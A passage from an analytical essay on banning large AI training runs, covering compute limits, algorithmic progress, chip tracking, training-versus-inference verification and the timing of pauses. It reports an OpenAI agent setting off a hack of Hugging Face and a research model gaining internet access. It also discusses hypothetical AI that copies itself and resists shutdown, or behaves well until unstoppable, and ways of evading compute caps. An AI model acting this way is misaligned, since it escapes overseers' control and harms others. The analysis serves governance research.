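Counting improvements also gives each one equal weight. The Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and it was one of the improvements that needed the least compute to develop. The work on how to balance model size and data, the other major source of progress they found, took about 10^23 FLOP.

Barnett projects that, if the trends continue to 2028, the median improvement that needs non-negligible compute will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, depending on why the compute has been growing. If researchers have used up the ideas that need little compute, a ban starting in 2028 would hold back research much more than Barnett's count of past improvements suggests. The ban would make less difference if they have used bigger clusters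 only because they had them.

### Inference, distillation, chips and scattered sites

A compute limit also weakens when developers improve a model after pre-training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest case. Epoch AI reports that the first of these improved on some mathematics and science tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. At the threefold yearly rate, one advance of that size shortens the time a limit would hold by about two years. In 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI did so much post-training on a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains.

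In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned in early 2025 that such methods would undermine laws based on the scale of pre-training. Caputo also thought that larger pre-training runs might be ceasing to produce worthwhile gains. The largest training runs have kept growing since, so a limit on compute still restricts something developers want, but larger runs are no longer the only way to improve models.

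Distillation from a stronger model can save even more. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Under MIRI's plan, GPT-6 Astra would remain available as a teacher. Distillation would help legal runs catch up with the best existing models, but by itself it wouldn't let them surpass those models. Distillation also inflates some estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually count only the student's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

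As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to break a limit set in FLOP, though the limit itself stays the same. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 million today would cost half as much in two years and about $35,000 in ten. With a further 2.8-fold yearly gain from better methods, a fixed budget would buy nearly four times as much effective compute each year as the year before.

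In one comparison, a developer always spends $1,000 while a leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The leader pulls ahead for some years, but then the gap in loss shrinks because each further increase in compute improves the leader's model by less. A ban would stop the leader, letting others catch up sooner. But small differences in loss could still mean large differences in ability, especially now that developers train models on more than human text. MIRI's proposed restrictions on chip research would slow the fall in prices.

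Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Barnett's *The Closing Window* treats this as one of the main ways somebody could train a dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor. Some of the research on dividing runs has ordinary commercial motives. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI suggests that once they can't get much longer, companies may spread them across more clusters. The leading companies and some smaller groups continue to publish better methods. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, and having internet providers or intelligence agencies look for signs of such runs. Each measure would extend surveillance to more people, and Barnett doubts that internet providers would catch a competent adversary.

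### What the human brain implies

The human brain shows that training could eventually become very cheap. A person learns to do skilled work from far less text than a language model reads. The brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years. A single H100 at full power uses that much in about seven months.

Estimates of how much computation the brain performs are much less certain. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, a commonly used figure, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit. At 10^16 operations a second, a higher estimate, it would take about six times the limit. In either case, human-level ability might one day need about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute or less.

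A person doesn't start from nothing, and these totals leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. The first AI systems able to replace human workers will probably need far more compute than a brain does. But nobody has found a reason why the requirement must stay far above the brain's, or why the brain should be the most efficient design possible. If the requirement fell to the brain's level, a government enforcing a ban would have to watch for projects that use no more energy than one person uses to think. Anyone designing a permanent ban would have to plan for this possibility, though it might not matter for a ban meant to last ten years.

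### Can the rules keep up?

To keep the same capabilities out of reach as methods improve, governments would have to divide the limit each year by the factor by which training efficiency had grown. At the tenfold rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^23 after one year and 10^21 after three. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^21 operations in less than a day.

The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink too. MIRI's 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit. Keeping it at two years would mean cutting the cluster to a single H100 after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or after 14 months at the tenfold rate, and governments would then be registering individual chips. Barnett accepts that compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

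A limit that started with a large safety margin would not need to fall so quickly. But nobody knows how large MIRI's margin is, so governments would not know when to start lowering the limit.

Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of them and interview them regularly, and a secret programme would have trouble hiring them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gains in pre-training come from data, the restrictions would also have to cover collecting and filtering text, which many people can do and which has many harmless uses.

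Restrictions on people would do little if AI systems could do the research themselves. Epoch AI's author estimates about a 15 percent chance that automated AI research would make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, a model trained within a 10^24 limit could match GPT-6 Astra's capabilities after seven months. The author thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent such a rapid gain, and a ban with monitored data centres would make the shortage worse.

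Ordinary research could run into the same shortage. Transformer has reported that AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find good training recipes before they commit to a large run. Many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow progress. If the biggest improvements show their value only in large runs, researchers who can't do those runs may never discover them.

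This is a good argument against applying the recent rates unchanged to a world with a ban, but a weaker argument that the limit would last. Only methods that work below 10^24 FLOP would weaken a limit set there, and researchers could keep testing these in legal runs with up to three times GPT-3's training compute, unless the research rules stopped them. Companies would have less reason to pay for the work, though, if they could not use the results in a larger model.

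Because progress compounds, even a partial slowdown, from tenfold to about threefold a year, would double the time for which the limit holds. But Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. For a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP to keep GPT-6 Astra's capabilities out of reach for twenty years, the compute needed to reach them could fall by no more than 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than the lowest estimate in the table. If the dangerous capabilities would take 10^28 FLOP today, it could still fall by only about 1.6-fold a year. A halt of that length would therefore depend on the research restrictions, or on governments repeatedly lowering the limit.

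## Is powerful AI easier to prevent before it has been demonstrated?

A ban adopted today would start from GPT-6 Astra and today's training methods. If governments waited two years, they would know more about the danger, but models would be stronger, training would be cheaper and there would be more chips. People who want an early ban think the delay would weaken a ban more than the extra knowledge would improve it. Much of their argument is about what happens each time a developer shows that an AI system can do something new.

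### Why a demonstration makes prevention harder

When one developer succeeds, the others learn that success is possible, even if nobody tells them how. Suppose a training project costs $1 billion and would earn $4 billion if it worked. Investors who give it a 10 percent chance expect to get back $400 million, so they refuse. Once a rival has succeeded, they might put the chance at 60 percent and expect $2.4 billion. Governments considering a military use can reason the same way, with the added worry that a rival already has the technology.

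This effect is weaker when investors are already convinced. The scale of Anthropic's spending on compute suggests that doubt about AI in general is not deterring much investment. A demonstration probably matters more for a particular approach that most developers had dismissed.

A demonstration also leaves behind a model that people can copy, sell and come to rely on. Barnett expects restraint to become less popular as businesses, armies and ordinary people build AI into what they do. Companies can win some support for AI in advance by promising future benefits. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, expects AI companies to be extremely powerful by the time governments need to verify a deal, and to lobby hard against unplugging chips that earn most of their revenue.

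A ban on training avoids part of this resistance because customers keep the products they have, which is one reason Barnett wants to exempt inference. But investors would still lose a great deal, because the investment in new data centres depends on models that don't exist yet. Marsh adds that delay makes any agreement harder to check, since every year there are more chips to find and China makes more of its own.

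### Which changes governments could reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* is the most systematic version of this argument. It describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
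| Strength of a compute limit | Better training methods; new kinds of AI and heavier inference | Training across scattered sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between states | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

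All five changes in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or software. Governments can in principle find and confiscate a chip, but they can't make researchers forget a method or prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model. The political obstacles look less permanent, since Barnett rates company influence as reversible and public dependence as only difficult to reverse. The most durable argument for acting early is therefore that discoveries and copies are almost impossible to undo, which applies to models a company trains in secret as much as to those it shows the public.

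The most extreme case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, on how governments might respond. The options include setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and trying to shut down the internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

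Barnett also describes how better methods can lead to a dangerous model, which somebody may then release. Untracked chips make both steps worse because they provide more unmonitored hardware for training and running models.

Barnett's most troubling claim is that governments would have no reliable warning before they lost control. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict before training a model what it will be able to do. There is no accepted way to measure whether a system could drive AI research to a dangerous level. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, with no probabilities attached, so a government can't use them to estimate how long it has.

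Barnett recommends milder policies than this analysis might suggest. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report on their models' abilities and improve relations between the United States and China. These measures would not halt development, but they would make a later halt quicker to impose. Even a well-prepared government could still act too late if no signal comes before the point of no return.

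### What AI had already done by December 2026

Some of what an early ban might have prevented has already happened. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The company's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Developers now know that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level.

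AI research matters more for a ban, because AI that speeds it up brings every later capability closer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

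The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, a detailed public demonstration would itself have spread the capability. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year.

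Anyone can also download the weights of capable models. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and cost a tenth as much.

A ban starting now would therefore come too late to keep AI out of AI research. Whether Claude already meets Barnett's definition of a dangerous model depends on how much help with AI research counts as substantial, and doubling the pace of that research might qualify. If Claude meets the definition, one of the changes rated almost impossible to reverse has already happened.

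Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI system that can do all of AI research without people, survive on its own outside a developer's control, or outperform humans at essentially everything. The strongest models also remain on a few companies' servers, because their developers have not published the weights. For a government acting now, early prevention would mean stopping developers from training more capable models and keeping the weights of current ones from leaking. This would achieve less than preventing powerful AI altogether, but it may prevent the most dangerous systems.

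### Do warning events make a ban more likely?

Demonstrations can also persuade people that AI is dangerous. A law that looks extreme while the harm is hypothetical may pass easily after an accident, so a government that waits might have far more support. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on this.

During a security test in July, one of OpenAI's agents set off a hack that compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Rozen 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lieu presented the bill as a response to AI that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

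The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who should give such an order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

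The accident produced a bipartisan bill within days, which is good evidence that warning events move legislators. But the bill deals with the kind of accident that had just happened. It would help officials stop a system already running, and its sponsors do not present it as a limit on training. It had not become law by December.

At the end of July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to the OpenAI accident, but the letter does not mention it. The signers say companies may be close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down deliberately,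 but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

The letter fits poorly with the argument about lobbying. These people work for the companies with the most to lose from a ban, yet progress in AI made them more willing to consider restraint. They also explain that this willingness may not be enough, because each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A leading developer can evidently halt its largest runs at short notice. But OpenAI treated the problem as a failure of containment and resumed once it had better controls, including a way to stop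 a job's output within 35 seconds, so another accident would not necessarily lead it to support a ban.

The public has been more willing to restrict AI than its growing use of the technology might suggest. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes show that the growth of AI creates opponents as well as people who depend on it. They are much weaker evidence of support for a ban on dangerous training, because a developer could satisfy all of those complaints by building elsewhere.

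These events suggest that visible harm makes some restriction more likely, and that governments strongly favour measures aimed at the harm people have just seen. Milder laws did not need an accident, since the European Union, California and New York adopted theirs before the July hack. A ban on training would be a far bigger step for a government, and plausibly only a much worse event would lead to one. That event would have to be serious enough to change minds but still leave governments able to act. Supporters of a ban worry most about an AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, and such an AI might never cause an event of this kind.

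### Preparing to regulate without a ban

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare on a huge scale while imposing few restrictions for now. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can predict what such systems will do or which rules will suit them, but governments will need some rules. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, and Winter and Bullock think a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

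Their programme includes company reports to government, published safety policies, independent audits, whistleblower protections and more model testing. They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. These measures would cost AI companies little. Governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money.

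Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty against developing frontier AI, and in April 2026 they doubted that one could pass soon. Their main objection is that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, a 1992 American law on home taping became largely obsolete once personal computers spread. A Californian bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock also think that research would continue in authoritarian states and that AI might prevent disasters such as pandemics.

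An early ban could also discredit later ones. If it works, its supporters have no disaster to point to, while people see the products they have lost. If the first limit was too low or easy to evade, politicians may be reluctant to try again when the danger is clearer.

The historical examples in *Radical Optionality* don't really support the worry that an early ban could collapse and discredit the idea. They describe rules that became irrelevant or, for nuclear power, lasted and kept a useful technology too expensive. Winter and Bullock themselves stress how hard rules are to change once adopted. An early mistake that persists is a serious problem, but it is the opposite of a ban that collapses. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, expects early restrictions to set a precedent and make later ones easier. Neither side has much evidence about AI in particular.

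Barnett would have governments do many of the same things this year as Winter and Bullock would, but they disagree about what counts as keeping options open. Winter and Bullock think a ban would close off the benefits of AI before anyone knows whether that is necessary, whereas Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model has been trained, it can never be restrained. If Barnett is right that this is irreversible, a government can't keep every option open merely by preparing, because a company may train such a model in the meantime.

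An if-then rule would solve this problem if governments could agree on whether its condition had been met. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for the risk from automated AI research, and in August 2026 it published a report on that risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The evaluators reached that view in November, with unusually good access to company data. A government relying on such a trigger would need to decide what to do after learning, months later, that a model had plausibly crossed it.

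### Would a pause be worth more later?

Even people who want a long halt disagree about when it should come. The AI Futures Project gives one answer in *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They keep AI from exceeding the level of top human experts between 2030 and 2035, then hold it there in a formal pause until 2040 while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario.

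Plan A therefore allows models far more capable than any that could be trained under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that people have to avoid AI's risks to benefit from the growth it brings. More capable models would also help with the safety research.

The plan is meant to make some of the later steps reversible. If the agreement collapsed, computing capacity built after it began would be at risk of destruction, either through kill switches controlled by the rival state or because each side had built its new data centres in a third country. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes both methods. They are meant to limit overhang, the rapid gains developers could make when a restriction ends because chips and methods accumulated while it was in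 force. Destroying chips would not erase the methods or the weights, which Barnett considers almost impossible to take back.

A week after the employees' letter, the group turned to what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains four options:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models, for instance by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers;
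- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes;
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps ones trained at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research;
- a ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

The group considers the risk ceiling best in principle. It would slow companies most when their work was most dangerous, and reward them for choosing safer methods. But it would need competent assessors who could resist pressure from companies and from a government that wanted to punish a particular company. The halt is crude, but the group believes the government could impose it with essentially no preparation.

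Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting now would clearly do good, while others think it would do little good or harm. They all support an immediate trial of milder limits.

The arguments for starting early are mostly about institutions. A government that plans to wait for a later milestone may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after developers have passed more dangerous ones. Early limits would also give regulators practice. The main argument for waiting is that a month of delay late in AI development, when very capable AI could help with alignment and governance, could be worth much more than a month of delay now. By this standard, a fixed compute limit gains time too early, because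 it stops progress while capabilities are still low.

Considering only the interests of people alive today, the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds that under many assumptions it would be best to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This plan depends on companies and governments stopping when the system is most valuable to them. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

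Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tested the claim about later months in a mathematical model. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month. A month's pause saves approximately

(safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces later hazards. The last term accounts for the harm existing models can still do while development is stopped.

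The numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Developers take 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. That corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. At the start, a month's pause with the usual share of compute going to safety research saves

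0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

The value of a month of pausing then falls, because less of the danger lies ahead and the current model becomes riskier to keep running. After about month 16, pausing does more harm than good.

Gan then compared different dates for a twelve-month pause in which companies move their capability research compute to safety. Starting immediately cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later date did better, even when safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helped meaningfully only if half of what researchers learned early also stopped applying to later models. In that case, the best time to start was just after nine months, which cut the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately.

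These results weaken the claim that better research tools are enough to justify waiting. But the inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, on which the whole calculation depends. Gan's model also starts when AI automates software engineering, so its early pause may still be years away. For a ban in 2026, the condition that favours waiting is more plausible, because lessons from today's models may not carry over to much stronger ones. A ban that stopped training without moving compute or people into safety research would gain less than the pause Gan describes.

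The main disagreement is whether anyone can safely keep an AI system strong enough to greatly help safety research. Plan A depends on keeping such systems under control for a decade. Scher and colleagues would stop developers well short of building them.

### A two-period example

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers are only an illustration, not estimates.

A government can ban large training runs now or wait. If it waits, it will find out whether the AI would cause a catastrophe, and will attempt a ban only if it would. Let

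- q be the chance that the AI would cause a catastrophe,
- L the loss from the catastrophe,
- G the growth forgone if a ban stops AI that would have been safe,
- p1 the chance that a ban now succeeds, and
- p2 the chance that a later ban succeeds.

A ban that fails costs nothing in this example, but it also rules out a second attempt. If the government acts now, its expected loss is

(1 − p1)qL + p1(1 − q)G

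The first part is a catastrophe that the ban fails to prevent, and the second is growth lost for nothing. If the government waits, it gives up no growth when AI is safe, and its expected loss is

(1 − p2)qL

Acting now is better when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to

(p1 − p2)qL > p1(1 − q)G

If p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 0.1 × L = 0.03L, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 × G = 0.45G. The government should then act now if the catastrophe would be more than 15 times as bad as losing the growth.

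| Change to the example | Acting now is better if |
|---|---|
| None | L > 15G |
| A later ban succeeds with chance 0.4 | L > 45G |
| A later ban succeeds with chance 0.5 or more | Never |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 percent | L > 165G |
| The danger becomes known in time only half the time | L > 11.25G |
| The danger never becomes known in time | L > 9G |
| The early ban costs a tenth of G and reveals whether AI is dangerous | L > 1.5G |

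Barnett's claim about missing signals affects the rows on whether the danger becomes known. If the government discovers the danger in time with chance r, its chance of preventing catastrophe by waiting falls from p2 to r × p2. With r = 0.5, waiting prevents catastrophe only 10 percent of the time. Even if the danger never becomes known, L must be nine times G for the early ban to be worthwhile, because the ban still has a 90 percent chance of stopping something safe.

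A short ban does much better if people learn enough during it. In the last row, the government lifts the ban if the AI turns out to be safe and keeps it if not. If nobody has learned anything by the time the ban ends, the government faces the same decision again, having forgone a tenth of the growth. The ban will have delayed development, but it may also have created an overhang that makes development after the restart faster than it would ordinarily have been.

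The result depends most on the gap between p1 and p2, each of which is the chance that governments adopt a ban multiplied by the chance that it works once adopted. The argument from demonstrations is mainly about the chance that a ban works, which falls as methods and models spread. Warning events mainly affect the chance of adoption. Suppose a ban now has a 10 percent chance of adoption and an 80 percent chance of working if adopted, while a later ban has a 50 percent chance of adoption and a 30 percent chance of working. The overall chances are 8 percent now and 15 percent later, so a campaigner who could make only one attempt would do better to wait.

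A government that already has the power to adopt a ban compares 80 percent with 30 percent instead, and at q = 0.1 it should act now if L exceeds 14.4G. An early ban can therefore be a poor bet for its campaigners but a reasonable one for such a government, given the same facts.

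## Would rival governments adopt a ban and keep to it?

A national ban would not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped large training runs, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country that acted alone could therefore give up growth and delay the danger only briefly.

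### How long one country could stop alone

A follower may need longer to catch up than its lag suggests. Part of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and once the leader stops there is less and less to learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for an unnamed leader and follower. Suppose the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of the gap G. The follower then catches up after

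T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan takes both numbers as inputs from the AI Futures Project. They imply that about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader, a share nobody has measured. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

The leading country could use the 12 months for safety research. In Gan's scenario, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering, an unrestrained race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leading country cuts it to 29 percent. This assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

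Slowing down unilaterally can increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the monthly risk ceiling that the AI Futures Project favours raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent when a rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most at the late, dangerous stages, so the follower catches up there and adds its own risk.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's reply when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. He answered "I don't know", because China might carry on.

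At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and their governments scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit training runs.

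If two rival governments feared powerful AI enough, each would prefer a joint halt to a race. But each might do better still by continuing while the other halted, so neither would rely on a promise it couldn't check.

### Counting and finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and three companies make the memory. Inspectors could count chips as they left these factories and follow them to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

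Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that around a million might stay unaccounted for. Investigators would also have to find the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified those housing about 15 percent of the chips.

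A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner was trying to hide it.

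Inspectors who can reliably find only large sites could enforce Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP far better than MIRI's limit of 10^24. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's. A site with 100,000 H100s would need almost four months.

Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

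The United States may require something similar to enforce its controls on chip exports. Large-scale smuggling is undermining those controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in November 2026, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately assured lawmakers that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Location signals would help most with chips whose owners cooperate, because an owner with something to hide could refuse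 to install the software.

Inspectors can avoid that problem by asking to see the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established method. It also proposes a new method, in which the authorities ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had secretly resold those chips couldn't return them.

### Telling training from inference

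Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know whether the chips are training a model or running one. Network traffic is a good clue, because groups of chips training a model work on different data and must combine their updates to the model after every step, while groups running a model can answer questions independently.

The difference is enormous. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of corrections, at two bytes each, comes to about 1.3 terabytes. If each group of chips sends and receives a set every ten seconds, it needs around 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second needs

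72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes a second

A cap on traffic between groups of chips could block large training runs without affecting inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two servers with two chips each. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second from one server to the other. Generating text, images and video stayed below one megabyte a second, although loading the model briefly exceeded that.

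Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the cap with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchange updates only occasionally. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but they concluded that the cap still worked. They regard further progress in such methods as the main threat to it. Their test used four chips and small models, and the measurements came from software that the chips' owner installs. In a real agreement, inspectors would have to make sure nobody had altered the software or added an unreported cable.

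Other researchers want more detailed evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a country could evade checks on total FLOP or on the split between training and inference, because these figures show too little about what each job did. An alternative is to record what goes into and out of a cluster, re-run a sample of the work on other chips and compare the results. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot of this on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on other racks against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, and both projects use racks, which are far smaller than data centres.

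| Method | What it could show | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Ready; other arms treaties already rely on it |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Works for large sites that nobody has disguised |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible soon for cooperative owners |
| Classifying work by power use and traffic | Whether a cluster is training a model | 95 percent accurate in one set of tests; nobody has tested it systematically against cheating |
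| Caps on network traffic | That a cluster can't do a large training run | Small prototypes |
| Re-running recorded work | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Pilots on racks |
| Secure counters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Research |
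| Joint approval keys | That no run starts without every government's consent | No prototype |

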